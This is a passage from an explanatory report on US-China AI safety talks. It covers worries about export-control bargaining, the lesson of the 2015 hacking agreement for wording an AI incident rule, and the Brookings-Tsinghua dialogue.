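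The other objection is that China will use safety talks to seek relief from export controls. Guest and Williams record a related complaint among American policymakers, that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to talk. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, predicted in April of that year that China would want to complain about export controls and that the United States would want to raise the use of AI in human rights abuses. It advised both sides to get through these subjects quickly and move on to common interests. China did raise export controls in Geneva the following month, so the objection has some basis. But the talks of September 2026 left chips out, and the two governments still agreed on the incident channel. Washington can also offer only information that it would be willing to share without getting anything in return, so that China has nothing to bargain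 over.

The 2015 US-China agreement on hacking banned theft carried out with the "intent" of helping companies, but neither side trusted the other to judge intent. ChinaTalk suggests that an AI agreement would avoid this dispute if it referred only to events both sides can observe, such as an agent entering a hospital's network, regardless of intent. ChinaTalk also recommends starting with one or two manageable subjects, as the two governments did with nuclear command in 2024.

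Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) replies to sceptics that its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University has depended on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Brookings helps run the dialogue and so is likely to value it, but the meetings did continue through some very bad periods in relations, which shows that both sides have reasons to keep talking. It is harder to tell what they have shared, because these meetings are usually private. Before one in Thailand in May 2024, two people involved asked DefenseScoop (2024) to publish nothing until the meeting ended, to "protect the process".
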